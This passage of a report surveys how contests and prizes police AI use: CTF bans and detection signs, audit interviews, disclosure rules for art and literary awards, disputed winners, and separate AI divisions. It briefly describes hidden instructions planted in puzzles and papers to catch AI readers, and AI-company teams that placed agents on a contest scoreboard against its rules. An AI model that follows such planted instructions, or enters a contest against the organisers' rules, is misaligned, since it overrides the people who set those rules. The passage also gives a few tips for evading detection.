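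CTFtime's top 50 teams fared worst, with RITSEC disqualifying 28 of the 36 that took part. This does not show that good teams cheat more than ordinary ones, because the organisers were looking near the top of the standings, where good teams tend to finish. The figure also counts whole teams, and some had members who followed the rules alongside others who secretly used AI and lied to their teammates about it. If each member of a ten-person team independently had a 14 percent chance of using AI, 78 percent of such teams would include someone who did, the same share that RITSEC disqualified. Other teams had not read the rules, and AI had become normal at similar events. The ban failed to change the habits of many leading teams, but they did not necessarily all set out to deceive.

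RITSEC also had no independent record of who had used AI. It reversed one disqualification on appeal, but nobody can calculate how many other honest teams it removed or how many cheats it missed. A team that used AI would have passed as honest if it submitted its flags at a human pace and learned its solutions well enough to discuss them. To measure the error rate, organisers would have to enter test teams, some with AI and some without, and see which ones the checkers identified as cheating.

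The signs will probably become less useful. Better models invent fewer flags because they solve more puzzles, and a careful cheat can tell a model to submit only flags it has confirmed. Entrants who have read RITSEC's account know to wait half an hour before answering. The organiser said it was an open question whether the methods would still work six months later.

RITSEC had already rejected an older trick, hiding instructions in a puzzle that only an AI would follow, because competent models now ignore them. Such traps still work in some settings. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a watermark in the papers to identify reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports violations in about 1 percent of all reviews, after a person inspected each flagged case. That figure is a minimum, because the conference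 tried to catch only this kind of violation.

The organisers of Brigham Young University's security contest expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams in 2026, but they banned 65 teams and delayed the results for days, according to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). If all 65 ranked above the tenth clean team, the organisers banned 65 of the top 75. They had disqualified very few teams the year before, though according to the same account, perhaps nobody was looking.

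CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) describes AI agents in the academy's own competition that submitted wrong flags faster than any person could. Some of those entrants were disqualified too. The rates at these events depend heavily on how many teams the organisers examined and how closely, so comparing the rates would mean little.

LakeCTF, which a student team at the Swiss university EPFL helps to run, combines a ban with supervision. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says that every team in its final had wanted something done about AI. EPFL describes an in-person final in which ten teams of eight competed for eight hours under a strict ban. Organisers can watch 80 people in a room, but not the much larger field that competes online to qualify.

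### Asking entrants to explain

RITSEC's simplest and most adaptable check was to ask teams it found suspicious to explain how they had solved a challenge. Teams that had done the work replied enthusiastically and often had opinions about the puzzle. Most of the others sent immaculately formatted documents and scripts that still contained the decorative messages AI-generated scripts often print. The people who wrote the challenges could tell fairly easily which teams had thought about them.

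An entrant's explanation is better evidence than the answer alone because it shows whether the entrant understands the choices behind the answer. Coaches told Pan and colleagues about catching students who could not explain their own programs. But RITSEC accepted written explanations, and disqualified some teams because their explanations were blatantly AI-written. A team with poor English might solve a puzzle honestly and then ask a chatbot to describe the solution. A cheat who expects to be questioned can also study the AI's answer first. A live conversation reduces both problems because the questioner can ask what would happen if one detail of the puzzle were different.

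Live interviews work best against contestants who paste in answers they could not have produced, and who do the most damage to a ranking. They will not expose a strong contestant who took one hint and understood everything else. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* calls such interviews effective but labour-intensive.

One elite programmer suggested to Pan and colleagues that contests hold an "audit lottery". After each round, the organisers would choose some correct solutions at random and briefly question the people who wrote them. In a round with 17,000 entrants, auditing one person in 100 would mean 170 interviews, or about 28 hours of work at ten minutes each. Someone who cheated in thirty rounds would have a 26 percent chance of facing at least one interview. Auditing one in 20 would raise the chance to 79 percent but take about 140 hours a round. A volunteer-run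 contest could hardly manage this every week, though it might after its most important events.

A random audit would also let the organisers estimate roughly how many people in the whole contest had used forbidden help, which RITSEC's checks could not do. It would select ordinary entrants as well as leaders, so the organisers could base the estimate on the share who failed to explain their work. They could then see whether a change in the rules made any difference.

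### AI companies on the scoreboard

Two of the teams RITSEC banned appeared to the organiser to be run by employees of AI companies on their employers' behalf. One was the work of staff at Anthropic. The other came from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose team identified itself when it asked RITSEC to lift the ban. The organiser objected that the companies had submitted flags and taken places on the scoreboard of a small university contest that had clearly told them not to. Testing their models on the challenges privately would have been acceptable, even during the event. According to the organiser, someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to stop it happening again. The organiser called this "the correct response".

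Companies have a reason to want live contests, because the problems are new and a model cannot have seen the solutions. *Benchmarking LLM*, a post complaining that Codeforces had taken no action after seven weeks, reports that a member who entered live rounds with AI gave this defence. The post suggests letting such people enter without affecting the ranking. That would require changing Mirzayanov's rule, which also covers people who take part in a rated round out of competition.

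Live contests also show how a model's performance changes during the event. Anthropic's *cyber competitions* describes an invitation-only contest in June 2025 at which Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Claude solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

A company can get the same information with the organisers' consent. In a 2026 cyberdefence competition for American students, Anthropic arranged for its AI to compete against ten college teams, openly identified as AI, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Each college team had eight students. Anthropic used up to 32 AI agents, and its team finished seventh of eleven.

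Organisers can also set conditions that protect the human contest. A judge at the ICPC finals told Pan and colleagues that a company had entered an unreleased model. For two hours, the model could attempt only problems that a human team had already solved, so its early successes could not mislead the students about which problems were easy.

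## Requiring human authorship and disclosure: art, film and writing prizes

Many organisers of creative prizes allow some use of AI, provided a person is still the author of the work, and some require entrants to explain what the machine did. One reason is that creative work is hard to supervise. Organisers of a programming contest that lasts a few hours can say fairly exactly what contestants must do for themselves, but nobody can watch a novelist for the two years a book may take. Another reason is that artists have always used tools and other people's help. Photographers let the camera choose the exposure, film-makers create explosions by computer, and novelists take suggestions from editors.

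Disclosure suits prizes that people judge. The formula behind a chess rating cannot allow for help, but a jury that knows a picture has a generated background can decide how much credit the illustrator deserves. Disclosure also separates people who use AI openly from people who hide it. The Beijing News' *AI作品接连获奖风波背后* (2026) quotes Li Yunkai, a lawyer specialising in AI and intellectual property, who warns against equating AI use with faking. Li argues that the judgment should depend on what the contest compares, what its rules say and whether the entrant was truthful.

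### Colorado and Sony

The game designer Jason Allen won the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made using the image generator Midjourney. The fair had no disclosure rule at the time, and Allen broke none of its other rules. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, Allen spent roughly 80 hours on the entry and won $300. Allen says the fair's officials knew about Midjourney, while the judges say they found out afterwards.

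Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reports that artists entering the Colorado State Fair in 2023 had to "disclose if art or artwork was created using an Artificial Intelligence Generator". Artists could meet that requirement with little more than a yes or no, so someone who spent 80 hours revising a picture could make the same declaration as someone who typed one sentence and submitted the first result.

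That year, the German artist Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition with an AI-generated image, then refused the prize, arguing that such images should not compete with photographs. My Modern Met's *Winner of AI Photo Contest Disqualified* says the picture fooled the judges. The organisers disputed this, saying that Eldagsen had told them about the AI before they announced the result and that the category welcomed experimental methods.

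### How much of the work must be human

Organisers have since written different tests. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, first announced in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* that AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship", a test loose enough that two voters could easily disagree about the same film.

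The Academy tightened its Oscar rules on acting and writing in May 2026. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be "human-authored". The Next Web notes that films may still use AI in visual effects, sound and editing. It is much easier to show who gave a performance than who wrote a script, because writers often work alone, without the many witnesses present on a film set. The Academy has reserved the right to ask for more information about AI use and human authorship. The Next Web also reports that producers will have to sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin", though this requirement does not appear in the Academy's announcement.

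The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, ruled in 2023 that only human creators can win. Their contribution to the part of the work that the award is for must be "meaningful and more than de minimis", or more than trivial. A song written by a human but sung by software can therefore compete for a songwriting award but not a performance award.

World Press Photo, an international prize for news photography, cares more about whether a picture still shows what the camera recorded. In late 2023 it said it would accept AI-generated images in its open-format category, then dropped the plan after photographers objected. Its rules for the 2024 contest allowed software that reduces noise or adjusts colours, but not AI enlargement tools, which add detail the camera didn't record. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) points out that many other contests ban AI without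 distinguishing noise reduction from generative fill, which adds new content to a picture.

Some literary prizes have clearer rules. The Women's Prize for Fiction (2025) requires each book to be "written by a single human author", which also excludes co-written books. A contest run by the Shandong Writers' Association and other Chinese bodies bans anything that AI has generated or helped to create, according to the Beijing News. That ban would exclude a writer who composed every sentence but took a chapter title from a chatbot, though the same writer would easily pass a test like the Grammys'.

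### The Nebula rule that lasted a few hours

On 19 December 2025, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), whose members nominate and vote for the Nebula Awards, tried both a permissive rule and a strict one. In *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025), SFWA announced that works "wholly written" with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were ineligible. Writers who had used one in any other way could stay on the ballot if they disclosed it when they accepted the nomination, and SFWA would tell voters how they had used it. The association's vice president gave "Trust the voters" as a summary of much of the philosophy behind that year's rules.

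Members complained at once. Jason Sanford, a member who reports on the field, raised several objections in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* (2025). He argued that a story written partly with AI would take one of the limited places on the final ballot from a story that a person had written alone, even if nobody voted for it. Its presence on the ballot would also make AI writing look legitimate. He added that the ban on wholly generated work was easy to evade, because someone could have a chatbot write a story, change a few words and enter it as partly human. Sanford did not expect such a story to be good enough to reach the ballot.

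The objection about places is sound. SFWA asked for disclosure only after members had chosen the finalists, so they would have nominated stories without knowing whether the authors had used AI. Earlier disclosure would have answered that objection, but not the one about legitimacy.

Within hours, SFWA's board voted twice and reversed the policy. In *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (2025), Kate Ristau, SFWA's president, announced that works written "either wholly or partially" by large language models were ineligible. Authors still had to disclose any use of one during the writing process, but SFWA would now disqualify them for it. SFWA apologized three days later.

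The strict rule brought the opposite complaints. One of Sanford's readers wondered whether SFWA would disqualify writers for using Google, which shows AI-written answers with its search results. *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process* (Friedman, 2025) predicted that people who disliked a winner would accuse its author of using AI, and quoted Sanford's warning against a "witch hunt". In an open letter that soon attracted nearly 150 responses, the writer Erin Underwood argued that some uses should not affect eligibility. The phrase "at any point during the writing process" covers asking a chatbot how tides work as well as having it draft a chapter.

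Writers also had no time to adapt. According to SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards Rules*, the award year runs from 1 January to 31 December, so writers had already finished nearly all the work that the new rule covered. An author who had asked a chatbot a question while preparing a story for publication in the spring could not undo that.

### Four disputed winners

In the best-known case of 2026, Nikon changed its mind about what a rule allowed in Small World in Motion, its competition for films taken through a microscope. In September it gave first prize to Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in China. Xu's video was supposed to show cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, in a child with a rare disease called primary ciliary dyskinesia.

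Robert Hirst, a scientist in Leicester who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years, said publicly that the cilia looked nothing like those of a patient. Other researchers noticed structures that "pop in and out of existence", according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026). A doctoral student reported that the source image appeared to contain an AI image generator's watermark.

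In a LinkedIn post, later deleted, Xu said that AI had served only to "distinguish and visualize features" in greyscale images reconstructed from super-resolution microscopy, and had not generated the video, the cilia or their movement. Xu believed this was within the rules and cooperated with the investigation, according to *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026). But 三立新聞網's *Nikon攝影首獎爆造假爭議？* (2026), published in early October, describes Xu as denying any use of AI.

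*Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026) reports that Nikon at first defended Xu's video, calling the AI a tool for enhancing microscope data, not for generating an image from scratch, and finding that it complied with the rules. After more protests, Nikon relabelled the video a rendition and reviewed it again. On 9 October Nikon Small World announced that the video had broken the rules on generative AI, and gave first prize to a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. Nikon said the decision was not a judgement of the entrant's intent, and promised to revisit its rules.

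The company did not explain why it changed its mind. A limit based on "enhancement" is hard to enforce, because software that colours a real structure and software that draws a plausible one can both start from the same greyscale file. A test of human authorship would not have helped much either, because Hirst objected that the video did not show what the caption claimed, and Xu may well have made most of the decisions behind it. TechSpot reports that some scientists thought Xu could have removed the doubts by sharing the original greyscale video.

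In July, viewers without specialist knowledge exposed two Chinese winners. The first-prize picture in a photography contest in Hohhot showed three sanitation workers resting on a bench. People noticed meaningless characters on the workers' vests, and some thought all three had the same face. The city's federation of literary and art circles confirmed that AI had generated the picture, revoked the award and suspended the contest. It also admitted weaknesses in its oversight and judging, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). The picture had won in a 2025 round, so the award had probably stood for months.

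The calligraphy entry with identical punctuation marks had won second prize in a contest run by Dongguan's emergency management bureau. The bureau withdrew the prize after an internal check concluded that AI had generated the work. The entrant denied that AI had made the whole piece, telling the bureau that the poem was original and the calligraphy was produced with Photoshop. If so, the bureau may have identified the wrong software, but the entrant still had not shown any skill with a brush. Li Yunkai argues that entering an AI-generated work in a photography or calligraphy contest is usually a false declaration, even if the rules do not mention AI, because everyone understands what such a contest is for.

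*The R.A.M.*, a picture of a ram, won first place at the Maryland State Fair in "Neon Lights", a special photography category that allowed "embellished" pictures. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the backlash led to new rules on generative AI. In *An open letter to the Board of Directors of the Maryland State Fair* (2026), the photographer Michael Wriston argued that the picture seemed to come from a text prompt rather than a camera, and so was not a photograph. If the entrant had started from a real photograph, though, "embellished" could reasonably cover the changes made to it.

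First prize was $11, and Wriston found it especially discouraging that someone had cheated for so little. But the small prize could equally be a sign that the entrant did not think of it as cheating.

Some organisers have withdrawn a prize without deciding whether AI was involved. The National Wildlife Federation disqualified a winning photograph of an owl because it was a composite, made from several pictures, and insisted that AI was not the reason, according to PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026). Critics who thought the owl's feet looked wrong were not convinced. In January a brand owned by the Chinese hotel group Huazhu cancelled the first prize in its photography contest because the winning picture broke a rule on originality, but never publicly confirmed whether AI had made it. Older rules like these let organisers avoid a difficult argument about proof, but leave other entrants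 unsure what is allowed.

### What honesty costs

Disclosure rules depend on entrants admitting that they used AI. Allen called Colorado's requirement a "discriminatory mark", and there is some evidence that the label lowers people's opinion of a work. Axios' *Why the Ohio State Fair AI poster struck a nerve* (2026) describes research led by the psychologist Danica Dillion, in which people consistently rated the same creative works lower when told that AI had made them. A jury may have good reason to do the same, since it is supposed to reward human skill, but only entrants who admit using AI would be rated lower.

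Suppose that declaring AI use reduces a strong entry's chance of winning from 10 percent to 7 percent. If losing the prize is the only penalty for hiding AI use, an entrant who cares only about the prize does better to hide it unless at least three in ten winners who hide it are caught. If exposure also does harm that the entrant would value at twice the prize, the threshold falls to one in ten.

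The strict Nebula rule makes silence more tempting for authors who have already used AI, because those who admit it cannot win. Even with the heavier penalty, admitting it would be the better choice only if at least one in three of those who hid it were caught. Without that penalty, all of them would have to be caught. SFWA could reply that a ban is meant to stop people using AI, which a mild disclosure rule hardly does. That is a fair defence for stories not yet written. Many writers will tell the truth anyway, but the rule then disqualifies them while those who hide their AI use remain eligible.

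Results at the fairs do not show how much judges mark down declared AI work. In 2023 AI users made 19 of the 55 entries in Colorado's digital art category, so the new label did not deter everyone. One of those works took third prize in the professional division. If the fair gave three prizes in each of its two divisions and no other AI work won, AI users took one of the six prizes, when about two would be expected from their share of the entries. But they would win one or none by chance alone about three times in ten.

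The Ohio State Fair had allowed disclosed AI since 2024. In 2026, an AI-generated poster beat 37 other entries and won $1,000. Reddit users called it "AI slop" and pointed out its misnumbered racing pigs and blurry objects. The winner had broken no rules, but the fair said it would change them for the following year. Other artists could easily conclude that disclosing the use of AI had only made the winner a target.

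### Declarations that nobody can check

Judges often cannot tell whether an entrant's declaration about AI use is true, even when the entrant claims to have used AI. Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards and came third. The organisers disqualified the picture after Astray told them it was real.

Whether AI wrote a winning entry can remain in dispute long after the judging, as with the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026). One winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. After the literary magazine Granta published the winning stories, the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to phrases in Nazir's that seemed typical of ChatGPT, and the detection program Pangram reportedly flagged the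 story. Nazir insists that it is his own work.

Granta asked the chatbot Claude about the story, and it replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). A chatbot's opinion about one story is weak evidence, and Sigrid Rausing of Granta conceded that "perhaps we never will know". The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, began reviewing the winning stories and its own procedures, its director-general announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). Scroll.in reports that the foundation stood by its judges and was convinced that the winners had not used AI. Granta nevertheless ended its long partnership with the prize, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*.

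Some entrants may not know whether they have used AI. When people claimed that prize-winning photographs at the 2026 Kentucky State Fair were AI-generated, one photographer replied that she had used Photoshop and Lightroom and was "new to all of it", according to WDRB. Both are ordinary editing programs that now include AI features, and a beginner may not know which buttons use them. Fair officials did not believe that any of the entries were AI-generated. The fair's rules required "the original work of the entrant" but did not mention AI, so they gave an honest photographer little guidance.

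Entrants may also have to describe work that someone else made. The New Zealand Book Awards Trust ruled two books out of its 2026 fiction prize after a bookseller noticed what looked like AI images on the covers, The Independent reports. The publisher, Quentin Wilson, confirmed that the covers contained AI-generated elements but said he had not fully understood this when he entered the books. He also told RNZ that the covers would have been made many months before the trust issued its guidelines. The writers, Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither, stood to lose their chance at a NZ$65,000 prize because of covers unrelated to the quality of their writing. The trust readmitted both books, accepting that it had done "collateral damage" to the writers, according to the New Zealand Society of Authors' *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards*.

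### Taking the prize back

Organisers reply that they do not have to catch every false entry before judging, because a signed declaration lets them withdraw the prize if they later find that an entry was false. Wriston asked the Maryland fair to make photographers attest that they had used a camera. Li Yunkai recommends that contests combine such declarations with a way for the public to report suspicious entries and a procedure for reviewing them.

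The declaration also makes it easier to recover money. According to the lawyer, Chinese organisers can normally revoke the award and demand the prize money and certificate back. They may also be able to claim compensation if the entrant knowingly made a false promise and caused them a loss. Criminal fraud is harder to establish because the entrant must have intended to obtain money by deception and the case must be sufficiently serious.

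These penalties may deter someone with a career to protect, but hardly anyone would go to court over Maryland's $11 or Colorado's $300. Honest runners-up have even less protection. Li Yunkai explains that they would have to prove that they suffered an actual loss and that the AI entry directly caused it. Organisers can help them more cheaply by correcting the result. Nikon published a new ranking, and Hasselblad, the camera maker, replaced a disqualified photographer on the shortlist for its 2026 Masters contest, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026). Hasselblad acted before choosing the winners, so the replacement could still compete for the main prize.

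Disqualification after an award also depends on somebody noticing. Scientists on social media challenged Nikon's winner, internet users challenged the Hohhot and Dongguan winners, and in New Zealand a bookseller spotted the covers. In each case the judges had missed the problem or had not looked for it. The public sees mostly winners, so someone who takes third place or a spot in an exhibition with an undisclosed AI picture runs less risk. The mistakes that gave entrants away, such as garbled writing and odd hands, are also becoming rarer as image generators improve. Photography organisers increasingly ask finalists for the original camera file, but novelists have no close equivalent to submit.

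At least one writing contest now puts the burden of proving human authorship on entrants. Its new rules, quoted in *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT*, allow it to disqualify any entry that lacks "satisfactory evidence of predominantly human authorship". FIDE shifts the burden of proof to chess players only after an extreme statistical result, whereas a literary jury may have only an impression of the style. Writers who save dated drafts can probably satisfy the jury, but someone who writes by hand and throws the pages away could lose a prize for a story they wrote without AI.

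## Separate divisions, a common AI for all, or no contest

Some organisers have given up on a single contest reserved for human work. They rank AI users separately, consider supplying everyone with the same AI, or stop ranking people altogether.

The case for separate rankings is that some people want to compete with AI and others without it. In a shared ranking, people who compete without AI lose to those who use it, while a ban forces people who want to use it to cheat or stay away. Figures from picoCTF, CyLab Academy's security contest for students, suggest that a shared ranking can end up measuring very little. In 2025 the leading team finished 1,500 points ahead of the fiftieth. In 2026 all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. CyLab Academy cannot see who used AI, but considers AI the most plausible main cause of the change.

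### AtCoder's two divisions

AtCoder plans to split its long optimisation contests into separate divisions. These contests last a week or more, while the short ones last a few hours. In both, a program earns more points for a better solution, such as a better plan for delivery routes.

AtCoder at first welcomed AI in these contests. Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* described AI as a support for human creativity and prohibited only systems that automatically generate many programs and select the best. AtCoder feared that with such systems, computing power would matter more than the entrant. The fear proved reasonable when an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 human participants in one contest, using $1,300 worth of computing.

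The rule then became hard to follow. AtCoder found that some ordinary chat services, given a standard request, would write a program, then repeatedly test and improve it, so entrants could break the rule without knowing it. AtCoder first planned to allow these services in long contests, but on 30 July 2026 it said it was considering two divisions.

AtCoder's *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), a survey of its members, proposes two divisions. Human Only participants would work without AI, with a few exceptions such as code completion, while With AI participants could use publicly available services. Everyone would solve the same problem and appear in the same standings, marked by division, but AtCoder would calculate ratings separately. AtCoder confirmed the plan in *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (August 2026) but set no date because it has to change its contest system first.

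AtCoder wants to preserve the pleasure of forming an idea, testing it and improving it, which people lose if a chatbot does all three. But long contests require a lot of code, and a complete ban on AI might keep out programmers who use it every day. Short contests require less code, so AtCoder will not split them into separate divisions.

It also raises the concern that more expensive subscriptions may allow longer reasoning, more attempts and several attempts at once. This had already caused trouble in an algorithm contest that permitted AI. AtCoder's *About the AI Usage in AGC073*, an apology from the problem-setter, explains that AI had solved one of the problems, apparently only on paid plans. The problem-setter had tested that problem on an expensive model until the usage limit ran out.

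Separate divisions would protect people in the Human Only division from rivals who can afford better models, provided everyone in it obeys the rule. In the With AI division, a student with a free account could still be competing against someone with the most expensive plan.

AtCoder would also have to check entrants in both divisions. Secretly using AI gives a larger advantage in the Human Only division than in a mixed contest, because honest rivals have no AI. In the With AI division, AtCoder would have to detect tools built for these contests, such as Sakana AI's agent, and private systems that automate the whole process. It would ban both because it wants to test how people solve problems, not how well they build AI systems. Even an AI image category can attract a false entry, as Miles Astray showed when he entered a real photograph of a flamingo.

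A separate division for AI-assisted work removes one motive for cheating, since people who like working with AI can do so openly. It will not deter someone who wants to be admired for working unaided when they did not.

### A human ranking without prizes

KalmarCTF, held online from 27 to 29 March 2026 (CTFtime, 2026), had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they used little AI. It reduced the temptation to lie about AI use by offering no prizes on that scoreboard. The RITSEC organiser, whose own contest banned AI outright a week later, wrote on sylvie.fyi that teams had no real incentive to lie and that other events could reasonably adopt the idea.

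Teams that used AI could compete for prizes in KalmarCTF's main ranking without lying. A false declaration would gain a team only a place on the unofficial human ranking, and would risk its reputation. Some teams might still lie out of pride, so the human ranking shows which teams did best among those that said they used little AI.

The student organisers of UMassCTF (2026) also said they withheld prizes from their "Old Fashioned" division because any tangible reward would encourage cheating. They relied on an honour system and rejected monitoring software as invasive. Teams could ask a chatbot questions or have it help with a script, but could not hand a whole challenge to an agent. Only the regular division offered prizes and points towards CTFtime's world ranking.

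Under this arrangement, teams that work without agents can have a fair match, but they have to compete against agents for anything that has value outside the contest. That may suit beginners who came to learn, but it is less useful to a student who needs a result for a job application. AtCoder cannot fully copy the arrangement, because its Human Only division would award a rating that members care about.

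It is also unclear how many people want a human ranking. Three players who commented on CTFtime (2026) praised KalmarCTF's human ranking, but people who comment on a contest they enjoyed are not a representative sample. *CTFs and AI* (2026) describes feedback from another security contest, Ph0wn, in which 80 percent held no grudge against AI and 30 percent just wanted to win, with or without it. About 10 percent said that AI ruined the fun when it solved a challenge easily. The survey probably missed some of the players who mind AI most, because they may have stopped entering such contests.

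An AI category can offend people. In May 2026 Recreate Games, the studio behind the video game Party Animals, faced a protest over a contest for AI-made videos. Notebookcheck reports that when the studio asked players what to do, 57.3 percent voted to cancel the contest, 34.6 percent to make it a non-AI contest and 8.1 percent to keep AI and add a human category. The vote took place during the protest, but it suggests that organisers can't count on separate categories to satisfy everyone.

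### AI systems that enter openly

Organisers have found it much easier to separate AI systems that companies enter under their own names. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced an official exhibition match between the finalists and an OpenAI agent. The top human would receive one million yen, plus a 600,000-yen "Humanity Prevails Award" if they also beat the AI. The agent won easily, so nobody received the award, but the ordinary prizes did not depend on the AI's result. An OpenAI agent had finished second at the 2025 finals.

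In April 2025 the security training company Hack The Box held a similar event with eight teams of AI agents and 403 human teams. According to CyLab Academy, five of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best finished just outside the top 20. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, companies report their models' scores on the same problems, while pupils compete with each other for medals.

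An exhibition needs little policing because a company that wants publicity for its model has good reason to identify it. The public can compare the model directly with human contestants, and nobody loses a prize to it. But an exhibition doesn't expose contestants who secretly consult a chatbot, so finals still depend on supervision to catch them.

### One AI for everyone

AtCoder is considering a more radical change for its short and long optimisation contests. Once AI is cheap enough, it may give each person a fixed amount of credit on an official AI service and prohibit all others. AtCoder does not want to prohibit more features each time models improve, and it expects that fewer and fewer people will write large programs without AI. A common service would make using AI part of the competition and reduce the advantage of a bigger budget.

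Limited credit is an attractive answer to the spending problem. Entrants would have to decide which ideas are worth a long attempt by the model and which they can test themselves. The results might also be useful to employers, many of whom want people who get good work out of AI at a reasonable cost.

AtCoder would still have to stop people using a better model on another computer, which would be as hard as enforcing a ban on AI. Entrants should be less tempted, though, because an outside model helps less when they already have a good one. AtCoder could also log each entrant's requests to the official service. If a program contained an elaborate idea that never appeared in those requests, AtCoder would have a reason to ask about it, although the entrant might have thought of it alone.

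Equal access to AI could also leave contestants with too little to do. OtterSec, a security company, argues that AI now solves most ordinary capture-the-flag challenges and that rankings increasingly reflect how much computing power a team can buy. Giving every team the same amount of AI credit would remove that advantage, but if the model could solve every challenge within the credit limit, teams would tie or luck would separate them.

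OtterSec therefore wants challenges that compare teams' solutions with one another. In one it ran in June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat the other teams. They chose different approaches, and OtterSec thought the ranking reflected their effort well. It does not yet know how to do the same for several other kinds of security puzzle. AtCoder's optimisation problems already give better solutions higher scores, so giving every contestant the same AI should work better there than in an olympiad where a model can get full marks.

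### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move, has allowed computer assistance for much longer. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. It does not give everyone the same computer, but strong engines are free, so money probably matters less than it does with paid AI plans.

Engines have removed most of the decisive games from correspondence chess. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter much. In the 32nd world championship, which Edwards won, nobody except the player in last place won or lost more than two games,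 according to a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*. One forum member checked a couple of the last-placed player's losses with an engine and found the final positions even, so some of the few decisive results may have had little to do with how the games were played.

When Tani (2026) wrote *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, and all of them were draws. The unfinished games may include some wins, because players tend to agree to a draw early when a position is equal.

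An opponent with an engine rarely overlooks a tactic, so the remaining skill is probably in choosing openings and deciding which lines deserve several more days of analysis. That skill may be real, but it has become hard to measure. If the best player in a 16-game final wins 6 percent of games on average and draws the rest, that player has more than a one-in-three chance of drawing every game and finishing level with much weaker players.

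The ICCF and others have tried to bring back decisive results. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) describes a trial in which a player who draws with extra material gets three points and the opponent gets one, while other draws give each player two. A member in another forum discussion, Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws*, mentions an experimental tournament in which the games start from set openings. One ChessBase reader objected that the rules of chess should not change because computers have spoiled the play, and that a championship between engines already serves the same purpose without people.

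But players have not abandoned the game. Tani reports that world championship entries were stable overall and that entries for the preliminary stage rose by about 23 percent in a year. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*, counts 841 new titles in 14 months, compared with 462 in the previous 12, or 56 percent more per month. A change in how players qualify for titles could cause such an increase even if their chess did not improve. A report to the ICCF puts the game's market at no more than a few thousand players worldwide.

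Kasparov tried advanced chess, a faster combination of human and engine in which each player consults a computer during the game but chooses the move. The aim was to raise the level of play and let the public see how strong players think with a computer's help. A player who overrules one of today's engines will usually choose a worse move.

Legalising engines freed the ICCF from deciding whether a good move came from a computer, but it still has to establish who is playing. Doren (2025), in *Report of the Rules Director*, describes work on duplicate and fraudulent accounts but keeps the methods secret to keep them effective.

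### Ending the contest

Organisers who stop a contest argue that awarding no prize is better than awarding one for the wrong person's work. Two made this argument in November 2026.

The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge asked school pupils, alone or in teams of up to four, to design and make a game. Its website lists more than 16,000 student participations over 12 years and announces that the 2026 contest was the last, but gives no reason (Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, 2026). Education Matters (2024) reported that the number of participants rose by 80 percent in 2024.

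PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled* reports that news of the closure came out when someone claiming to be a judge posted about it on Reddit. Cathy Zemaitis of the Australian Council for Educational Research, which ran the contest, then told the magazine it had closed because AI was "making it harder to judge what students made themselves" and was moving the programme away from its original purpose, Parrish reports. The advertised prize was a hoodie printed with artwork from the winner's game, so a modest prize does not stop entrants from using AI, particularly when they may not regard it as cheating.

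The closure also punished pupils who had done nothing wrong. One parent wrote that their teenage son and his friends had met regularly for years to work on their games, and that the contest had given them confidence. The council could have questioned the leading teams; ten minutes each with 30 teams would have taken five hours. That might have protected the prizes, but judges would still have had to choose the 30 from entries that included AI-generated games. It also would not have ensured that the other pupils were learning to make games.

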